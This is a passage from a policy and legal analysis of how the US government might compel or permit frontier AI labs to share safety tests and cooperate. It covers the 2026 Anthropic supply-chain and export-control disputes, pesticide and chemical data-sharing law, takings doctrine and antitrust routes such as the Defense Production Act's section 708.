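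By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 act on 25 September, by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. In the majority's view, Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its motives didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national-security threat.

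On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The designation stands for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating it as binding.

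The majority's reasoning doesn't obviously let the Pentagon designate a lab for refusing to cooperate with its competitors. It concerns a supplier changing how its own product works, and a lab that withholds research from a competitor doesn't change its product.

The free-speech ruling would be easier to reuse. If the Pentagon required its AI suppliers, by contract, to share safety-test results with one another, and called the term essential, a lab that refused would lose the business and might find it hard to prove retaliation. The Pentagon already standardises terms across its AI contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth gave it 180 days to make all of them allow "any lawful use".

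Using this power could also discourage the safety work that a government wants from labs. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who argue that the ruling discourages AI developers from adopting safeguards, since any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. The officials have taken a side in the case, but their concern is reasonable, because a lab that expects trouble over a safeguard has less reason to develop it and no reason to tell others about it.

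### The June 2026 export controls

In June the administration used a different power, export controls, against the same company. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to voluntarily withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify pulling the models so broadly. The administration then placed both under export controls.

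Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so in theory Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the company said it could not block foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time, and it withdrew both models worldwide. A legal-technology firm with developers in Canada sued the government, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls.

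The White House at first told reporters that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. It reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

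The department could stop a company from supplying its product, but an export control does not oblige a company to supply a competitor. Still, a government that can take a product off the market overnight can bargain over the terms of its return, and some cooperation among competitors did follow. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for judging how severe a jailbreak is. It is unclear whether officials asked for the standards. The companies may well have wanted them anyway, because an agreed scale would make it harder for anyone to treat a minor flaw as an emergency.

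Export controls can also hinder cooperation. If a control covers a lab's own foreign employees, it presumably covers a competitor's too, and frontier labs recruit worldwide. A government that ordered labs to give one another access to a controlled model would have to license the exchange or restrict it to American staff, and the restriction would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

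### Requests with powers behind them

Most of what the administration has asked of the labs is formally voluntary. In early June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks frontier developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for deciding which models qualify and assessing them. It also directs them to set up a clearinghouse on AI cybersecurity with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is more relevant to cooperation than the review, because several labs could use it to exchange warnings with each other and not just report to the government, but they don't have to join.

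Lau and colleagues report that at the end of the month the White House made a more specific request, asking OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted American organisations. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models, but it complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred method.

OpenAI must have known that Anthropic had refused a similar request earlier that month and that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic. If a request counts as compulsion when refusing it leaves a lab worse off, the request to Anthropic was compulsion, and the one to OpenAI was probably close to it. Executive Order 14409 is harder to classify because it names no penalty for refusing, but after June no lab could be confident that it could refuse without ending up worse off.

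A threat can work without being legally sound. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been deliberate. By then, other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic held out, won one case and is still fighting the other, so the record of such threats is mixed. They have also been most useful for things that anyone can see, such as whether a model is on sale, and a lab's research findings aren't visible in that way.

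Threats also work badly if a lab can't tell what would satisfy the government. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". A lab can respond to an unclear demand about a release by delaying the release, but several labs would probably find it harder to plan years of joint research around unclear demands.

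The government can attach conditions to its contracts. A national-security memorandum that Trump signed in June requires agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. But the government can make exceptions for products it badly wants. The National Security Agency reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a waiver. A lab with the best model in some field therefore has some bargaining power, including if the government asked it to share with competitors.

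The White House accord of September 2026 is formally voluntary. Each signatory can carry out the steps that now have dates, such as appointing an external auditor, on its own. The auditor might matter most for cooperation. If several signatories hired the same one and their contracts allowed it, the auditor could pass a warning from one to the others, as in the scheme for coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The government could encourage sharing an auditor without a new law by approving only a few.

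### What Congress might change

The DPA's main powers are temporary, and most were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, extends them to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September.

The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for a broad range of programmes but doesn't name the DPA. The DPA extension still very probably became law with the rest, because the August draft also extended a law on sharing cyber threat information, and DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that this law's protections now run until 11 December.

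In early December, the government's strongest power over the labs was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it. Congress could easily do so again. Before the November elections, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short funding law, perhaps into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes, with extensions for some expiring programmes. But a power that Congress renews for a few months at a time is an unreliable basis for a research programme lasting years, because a lab could reasonably stall and see whether the law survived.

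A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA until September 2031 and narrow Title I, letting the president use the priorities power only in response to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency. This may be a weaker limit than it appears, because the president declares national emergencies himself. But he would have to do so openly, and a general wish for safer AI would no longer be enough. The bill would also make joint research easier to subsidise, by removing the need for an act of Congress when a set of Title III purchases and subsidies exceeds the threshold. It cleared its committee 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

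Other bills deal with frontier AI directly. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year, and report critical incidents to federal regulators. The same two members wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan has been reworking. According to Lau and colleagues in their November roundup, Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Her version would override only less strict state AI laws, while the June draft would have put a three-year pause on state laws on developing AI models.

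No reported provision of either text would require a lab to give anything directly to a competitor. Labs would have to report to regulators and give auditors access. Competitors could read any safety framework a lab published, but a framework describes what the lab intends to do, and the lab can write one without revealing how its tests work or what they found. The antitrust exemption proposed by Senators Banks and Schiff would permit labs to share with each other but not require it.

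The June draft sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the sharing game, which uses invented payoffs, a lab that officials would catch nine times in ten was deterred only by a penalty of about $333 million, equal to about eleven months of maximum fines for a single violation. At a detection rate of one in ten, the penalty had to reach $3 billion, or more than eight years of fines. Real labs may have less to lose by sharing than the labs in the game, but the draft's penalties suit a duty to file reports better than a duty to help a competitor.

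The politics may soon change. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. A group of business leaders wants incident reporting to be mandatory and the government to have the power to halt dangerous deployments. Both proposals would again create duties to the government.

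If the new Congress wanted to require rival labs to cooperate on safety, it could build on the FRONTIER Act, which already includes incident reporting and audits. A clause requiring regulators to pass the safety lessons from each incident to the other covered labs, with trade secrets removed, could be quite short, though deciding what counts as a trade secret would take longer than drafting it.

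## Has any law made competitors share safety data?

Congress passed a data-sharing clause for pesticides in 1972, but disputes over what counted as a trade secret nearly stopped the government from approving new products. A 1978 revision, still in force, lets a company rely on a competitor's safety studies, sometimes after a waiting period and usually for a payment. The European Union has applied a broader rule to industrial chemicals since 2007. Both laws create a duty between competitors, but neither makes them do research together.

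### Pesticides in the United States

To register a pesticide under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies of its effects on health and the environment. These studies are expensive. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data it submitted, according to Justice Blackmun's 1984 Supreme Court opinion. If a second company wants to sell a similar product, repeating the studies takes time and money and produces little new information.

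The 1972 law gave the second company a compulsory licence, permission from the state to use something protected without the owner's consent. EPA could rely on the first company's studies if the second company offered to pay, and EPA set the price if the two couldn't agree. However, Congress exempted trade secrets without defining them. EPA took the term to cover little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but several companies persuaded courts that it could also cover health and safety studies. As a result, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), EPA was bogged down in cataloguing data, the industry was suing over it, and new registrations "ground to a virtual halt".

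In 1978 Congress removed health, safety and environmental data from the exemption and stopped asking EPA to set prices. The large chemical manufacturers helped design this compromise. They wanted to keep their right to payment, and the companies waiting to register similar products wanted approvals to resume.

EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* describes two periods of protection. For ten years after a company first registers a new active ingredient, competitors need the company's written permission to rely on its studies. Registering minor uses can extend this period by up to three years. From then until 15 years after the company submitted the studies, competitors can rely on them without permission if they offer to pay. If a company submits its studies in 2026 and gets its registration in 2028, competitors need permission until 2038 and then have to offer payment until 2041. After that,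 they can rely on the studies for free.

If the two companies haven't agreed on a price, or on a way of reaching one, within 90 days of the offer, either can start binding arbitration. They split the arbitrator's fee, and a court can overturn the decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. An owner that refuses to take part forfeits its payment, and a newcomer that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration. EPA doesn't wait for a price before approving the newcomer's product, so once the exclusive period is over, the owner can't keep a competitor off the market by haggling.

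Under this system, a competitor can benefit from a study without reading it, because EPA counts the study towards the competitor's application. A different part of the law lets EPA disclose most health and safety data to the public. It protects manufacturing processes and some ingredient details, and it bars EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the owner consents.

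The 1978 scheme still led to long disputes. Its first arbitration decision, between Stauffer Chemical and PPG Industries, took many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. Stauffer claimed that the award was some $50 million too low, and PPG sued to have it set aside. There had been only two arbitration decisions by 1986, according to a law-journal article on FIFRA compensation published that year, and neither had resolved which standard arbitrators should use to calculate the price. Perhaps most companies were settling privately or waiting to see whether the scheme would survive in court. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) describes a ruling, 24 years after the reform, that companies could enforce these awards in court.

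### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Companies registering the same substance must do so jointly, and one of them, the lead registrant, submits the hazard data for the whole group. A member can submit some of its data separately if, for example, joint submission would be disproportionately expensive for it or would reveal commercially sensitive information, but it remains part of the joint registration.

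The duty to share is strictest for tests on vertebrate animals. A newcomer must find out whether a study already exists and, if it does, must ask for it and may not repeat the test. For other studies, the newcomer can choose whether to ask. Whenever a newcomer asks for a study, both companies must make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory division of the costs. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary for registration, others can use it for their own registrations without paying.

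In 2016 the European Commission adopted an implementing regulation with more detailed cost rules. Companies have to itemise what each study and the administrative work cost, and agree how to reimburse earlier members when new ones join. A newcomer pays only for information it needs for its own registration. If the companies can't agree how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares.

A newcomer that can't get a study on acceptable terms can take the dispute to the agency. The agency examines whether each side made every effort to agree, and if the owner is at fault, it can let the newcomer rely on the study. The agency doesn't set a price, but the owner can then claim a share of its costs in a national court.

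REACH has nothing like FIFRA's ten years of exclusive use. FIFRA was partly meant to reward companies for developing new pesticides, while REACH puts more weight on avoiding repeated animal tests. AI safety seems closer to REACH, because a test that could prevent an accident helps other labs most if they get it right away, and ten years is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

### When a trade secret is property

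Monsanto argued that the 1978 rules took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. A district court agreed and blocked the rules, finding that they gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 1984 but accepted part of Monsanto's argument.

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. The owner's essential right is to exclude others, so once competitors can see or use the secret, the owner has lost its property, even if it can still use the data to develop other products.

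Disclosure is not always a taking, though. Courts consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The third factor decided this case, and the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study:

| Date of submission | What the company could expect | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
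| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA gave no assurance about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | FIFRA guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | Yes, if compensation fell short |
| From 1 October 1978 | FIFRA set out when EPA could use or disclose the data | No |

A company that submitted data after September 1978 knowingly accepted the rules in return for the right to sell its product. Monsanto called this an unconstitutional condition, but the Court held that such conditions were allowed if the company knew about them and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could also have skipped registration and sold a pesticide only abroad. Between 1972 and 1978, however, the government had promised secrecy, and it had to pay compensation if it withdrew that promise.

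Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about data submitted before 1972. She thought companies had good reason to expect confidentiality then too, because a general criminal statute already prohibited officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority. The majority replied that the statute did not guarantee confidentiality, especially in an industry that had long been the focus of public concern and regulation.

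The Constitution allows the government to take property only for public use, and the district court had thought that helping Monsanto's competitors was a private use. The Supreme Court held that avoiding duplicate research and increasing competition were public purposes, even though competitors benefited most directly.

The Court also held that a company can't get an injunction against a taking that the law authorises if it can sue the government for compensation afterwards. If Congress clearly required labs to share data, a lab might therefore have to disclose first and sue for money later. A lab could still ask a judge to stop an order under the Defense Production Act by arguing that the act doesn't authorise it.

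### Who sets the price?

Thirteen large chemical companies challenged FIFRA's arbitration scheme in a separate case, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. They argued that Congress could not leave compensation disputes to arbitrators with so little court review, because Article III of the Constitution gives judicial power to judges with secure tenure and pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme. The right to payment came from FIFRA and was part of a public programme that companies joined voluntarily. EPA could enforce the scheme without a court order, by cancelling a registration or letting a competitor use data for free. The justices also noted that Congress could have charged newcomers a fee and subsidised the companies that produced the data. They did not decide whether the law was too vague about how to calculate the payment.

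An AI law could therefore probably use arbitrators too, but Congress would be wise to give them a formula for payment. Stauffer claimed a shortfall of $50 million, which suggests how far apart two companies can be when the law doesn't specify whether the newcomer owes a share of the study's cost or a share of its value to the newcomer.

### A data-sharing law for AI

Suppose Congress required labs, starting in 2028, to give their tests for dangerous capabilities to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before releasing a frontier model. Other labs could then pay to use the tests and results. To decide whether the government owed a lab anything more, a court would first ask whether the lab had disclosed a trade secret.

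A lab would have to show that it had kept the information secret and that the secrecy gave it an advantage. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that this is easier for specific working details than for a general summary. The questions and software in a test for hacking ability would probably qualify, but a statement that the lab runs such tests would not, and neither would anything the lab had already published.

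The court would then ask what the lab could reasonably have expected. A lab that developed and submitted a test after the law took effect would have known that competitors could use it. Under the Monsanto ruling, sharing such a test would normally not be a taking, and Congress could set the price.

This depends on treating permission to release a model as a benefit the government can grant on conditions. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court read the Monsanto ruling narrowly. It described permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as a valuable government benefit, but held that selling raisins was not one, so the government could not make growers surrender part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. A lab would argue that it has never needed federal permission to release a model, and that Congress had invented the benefit to attach the condition. The government's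 case would be stronger for models that could help someone build a weapon than for ordinary chatbots.

The government would find it harder to make labs share tests they already had before the law. If a lab had given CAISI a test under an explicit legal guarantee of secrecy, the lab would be in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, and the government would probably have to pay. If the test had never left the lab, an order to hand it over for nothing in return would look even more like a seizure. The Monsanto ruling does not directly cover that case, because Monsanto submitted its data to obtain registrations.

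Congress might instead require companies to share old tests as a condition of continuing to sell existing models. California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including for systems released since 2022. xAI sued, claiming among other things that the law takes its trade secrets. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any. But he says the argument that companies accept disclosure by choosing to enter the market is "considerably weaker" for services they already provided, since they can no longer opt out.

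xAI's challenge to California's training data disclosure law is unresolved. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law, but wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

A case about an Oregon drug-pricing law could matter more. The law requires drug makers to report pricing information and lets the state publish their trade secrets if disclosure is in the public interest. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling against the law. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay confidential (SCOTUSblog,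 *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked for the federal government's view. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at a business-oriented advocacy group, takes the request as a sign of interest in the case.

If the answer is yes, AI labs' claims will weaken as regulation of their industry grows. But that might not help the government obtain secrets from the early 2020s, when the United States had little AI regulation. Hattingh argues that labs should have expected some regulation to follow. A court could agree and still doubt that labs should have expected to share their tests with competitors.

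### What would the government owe?

Suppose a lab spent $20 million developing a set of tests, and keeping them secret is worth $300 million to it, which is the cost of disclosure in the sharing game at $100 million per unit of payoff. If five labs split the development cost equally, the other four pay the lab $4 million each, or $16 million in total.

If the new law covered a test from the start, the lab would probably have no constitutional claim to more compensation. If the government had promised to keep the test secret, the lab could seek the other $284 million from the Treasury for the test's lost market value. The amount the lab could recover would depend far more on when it submitted the test than on how the arbitrators divided the costs.

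Congress could avoid most such claims by applying the law only to new tests. This would give up less than it might seem, because labs have to keep developing harder tests as models improve, and many old tests will soon be of little use. Exempting everything a lab calls a trade secret would be a much worse way to avoid these claims. Hattingh notes that the main state laws on catastrophic AI risks, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt trade secrets from disclosure. In a law about sharing with competitors, such an exemption would invite the same kind of litigation that delayed pesticide registrations in the 1970s.

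The $300 million also includes only the advantage the lab loses to its competitors. Under the Monsanto ruling, this is separate from sales a company loses because disclosure reveals that its product is harmful. If customers left because a test showed that a lab's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government would owe the lab nothing for those lost sales.

A price based on cost repays part of what a lab spent but doesn't reward it for developing a better test than anyone else, so labs may do only the testing the law requires. A higher price would give them more reason to innovate but would be harder to calculate. In either case, the law should probably copy the rule that approval doesn't wait for the price to be settled. Many months of arbitration would be tolerable if the other labs were already using the test.

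### Are AI tests too different from chemical studies?

A study of a pesticide ingredient is useful to every company that sells that ingredient, so a newcomer that can rely on it saves the cost of the whole study. AI labs sell different models, and each lab would still have to test its own. If one lab shows that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, a regulator learns little about a competitor's model. AI tests are also less standardised, and two labs may use different questions, tools and definitions of success.

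This is a serious objection to copying FIFRA's rule on results, but it applies less strongly to methods. A lab that receives a good test doesn't have to design it and may discover a danger it had not thought to look for. Sharing methods is also less likely to intensify a race than sharing scores, which show who is ahead.

A regulator can create some standardisation itself. EPA decides which studies an application needs, and its forms match each one to a numbered guideline. CAISI could specify a core set of tests for every frontier model, with agreed scoring, and leave labs free to do more. But AI capabilities change much faster than the toxicity of a chemical, so CAISI would have to revise the set constantly. A lab that passed the standard tests might also stop looking for dangers those tests didn't cover.

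Sharing an AI test can also spoil it. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may do well or badly for reasons mostly unrelated to its real abilities. CAISI could keep some questions secret, run the test itself on each lab's model, and charge the labs for the cost. EPA similarly relies on a study without giving the competitor a copy. The labs would learn less about designing their own tests, but they would have to reveal much less to each other.

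## Does antitrust law forbid the cooperation, and can the government lift the ban?

If Congress ordered labs to share their safety tests, obeying would hardly count as a conspiracy. Labs that arrange the same exchange themselves lack that defense, and US courts are suspicious of agreements among competitors. The legal risk is modest for most joint safety work but much greater for an agreement to slow down AI development. The government can reduce the risk in several ways, but these only permit cooperation, so a lab can still decline.

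### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw many ordinary business contracts.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the competitors made such an agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons. The Justice Department can also prosecute the people involved, who face up to ten years in prison.

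Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can defend the agreement by showing its benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs rarely win, but the cases can last for years.

Both tests require an agreement, so a lab that stops training a model on its own initiative is not liable under either, even if it hopes its competitors will follow.

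Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition was good for the public.

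Labs could still argue that joint testing gives customers safer models, since courts recognise a better product as a benefit. They would have more trouble arguing that the public is better off if labs compete less. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not the labs' customers. This seems reasonable, but few general counsels would want their company to be the first to try the argument in court.

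### From threat warnings to a slowdown

Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures, which reveals little about a company's prices, costs or plans. A year later, Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

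A warning about a new jailbreak is much like a warning about a computer virus. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in reading the 2015 act to cover safety research shared between labs, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. The act's protections are due to lapse on 11 December 2026. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would extend them through fiscal year 2035. According to ArcaMax, Congress had not agreed on a long renewal partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

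Joint evaluation would probably fall under the rule of reason. The main danger is what labs learn about each other. If Lab A tests Lab B's unreleased model, it learns what B will soon sell and how good it is. A might then delay its own model or charge more for it. The labs could reduce this risk by using testers who have no part in product decisions. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have kept their 2025 tests to public models because they feared regulators, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

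Common release standards are riskier. Suppose the labs agree that nobody will release a model until it passes a test for hacking ability. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards, but established companies can use a standard to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let a verdict for the plastic manufacturer stand. If large labs wrote a test that cost millions of dollars to run, smaller developers could make a similar complaint. A standard that also set a common release date would come close to an agreement to limit output.

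An agreed slowdown carries by far the most antitrust risk, because competitors would be promising each other to develop or release less. Felstead compares versions of the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, but a court could find a signed pausing agreement illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

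A slowdown without commitments, verification and penalties probably won't last, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that the labs had an agreement. Even a unilateral promise can become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement to limit output.

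### How carmakers shared smog research

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, and their trade association. The companies had been working together on vehicle pollution since 1953, when smog was already a serious problem in Los Angeles. In 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. Their cooperation looked like the kind of joint research a government would want.

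The government alleged that the companies had used the programme to avoid competing over pollution control. According to its complaint, they had agreed not to install new devices until a date that suited them all. The government said this agreement had delayed a device for recirculating engine fumes in the early 1960s, and that in 1964 the companies had tried to put off exhaust controls until the 1967 model year. California then approved exhaust devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers found they could meet the earlier deadline with their own designs.

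They settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree ended the patent agreement and required the companies to license the patents royalty-free to anyone who asked. It also restricted them from exchanging confidential research on emission controls and from filing joint statements with regulators about emission standards.

The case was settled, so no court decided whether the research agreement was illegal. It is more useful as a warning about incentives. A pollution device made a car more expensive without making it more attractive to most buyers, so a carmaker gained little by installing one first. Regulators could hardly require a device if no company had a working one. Some AI safeguards create similar incentives because they make a model slower or lead it to refuse more requests. Labs in a joint safety programme might benefit from agreeing that such a safeguard wasn't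 ready.

A government that sponsored joint research could guard against this by letting any lab adopt a safeguard before the others. It could also fund outside researchers. Without the outside suppliers, California might have had to accept the carmakers' claim that exhaust controls would take another year.

The carmakers allegedly agreed to delay equipment that would reduce smog, whereas AI labs that agreed to slow down would be delaying the hazardous technology itself. But in both cases competitors promise not to release something before an agreed point, and a judge reading the agreement may find it hard to tell whether the public benefits from the delay.

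### What the government can offer now

Existing law gives the government three ways to reduce the antitrust risk, and Congress could add a fourth by passing the exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July 2026.

| Route | What protection a lab gets | Does it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | The rule of reason, and lower damages if it loses | No |
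| **Business review letter** | The Justice Department says it doesn't plan to sue | Only if the department agrees, and others can still sue |
| **Section 708 agreement** | A defence in court | Doubtful |
| **Banks and Schiff bill** | A defence in court | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, when supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the triple damages awarded in an ordinary antitrust case.

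Suppose customers prove that a joint venture cost them $500 million. Ordinarily they could claim $1.5 billion and collect all of it from one member. In the sharing game, at $100 million per unit of payoff, mutual sharing was worth $200 million to each lab. A lab that expected to pay all the damages would refuse to share if it thought the chance of losing in court was above about 13 percent. If the venture had given notice, the damages would be $500 million, and the lab would accept a risk of up to 40 percent.

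The act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research results, so well-drafted joint evaluations could qualify. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output. The carmakers' joint research might well have qualified if the act had existed then, but their alleged agreement on installation dates would not have. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability.

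A business review letter is quicker than passing a new law. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department cleared a platform for companies to exchange cyber threat information. But a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the companies have to disclose their plans in some detail.

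The department and the FTC used to offer more general reassurance in their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, but withdrew these as outdated in December 2024. They later opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, but apparently hadn't issued new ones by 17 November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation fitted within existing law or needed clearer guidance.

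Restoring the old guidelines wouldn't be enough. Under them, the antitrust agencies promised not to challenge most research collaborations as long as at least three other comparable research efforts remained independent. A government would probably want every frontier lab in the project, which would then fail this condition.

The lack of guidance matters because company lawyers tend to be cautious. Schnabel and Crane write in Just Security that the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. In off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often name this uncertainty as a main reason for the lack of collaboration. A lab that would rather keep its findings to itself could also give this reason.

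### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which covers government-sponsored agreements among competitors, gives the government a much larger role. Unlike the act's main powers, section 708 is permanent, so labs could still have used it if Congress had let the rest of the act lapse in December 2026. An agreement goes through these steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
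2. The sponsoring agency consults the Attorney General and the FTC, and needs the Attorney General's approval before it starts talks with companies.
3. The agency and the companies draft the agreement at meetings that the agency announces in advance. A federal official chairs them, and the agency keeps a transcript.
4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General then has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
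5. The sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC monitor what the companies do. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

The antitrust defence covers only what a company does to develop or carry out the agreement. The company has to prove that it followed the terms, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. During an emergency, section 708 can also protect a company that breaks a contract because it is carrying out the agreement. That might help a lab that diverted computing time from paying customers to a joint safety project.

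Officials have mostly used section 708 to increase the supply of goods or services. The Maritime Administration uses it to arrange in advance for commercial ships to support the military. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. The Energy Department began using it for a consortium of nuclear-fuel companies in 2025, after the president ordered the energy secretary to seek agreements under section 708.

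An agreement to develop tests for AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons would fit this pattern fairly well, because it would prepare the country for a threat. The section refers to preparedness programmes and the expansion of productive capacity, so an agreement to release fewer models would not fit. The administration could call a slowdown a preparedness programme, but that reading is untested, and labs that relied on it could lose billions in court.

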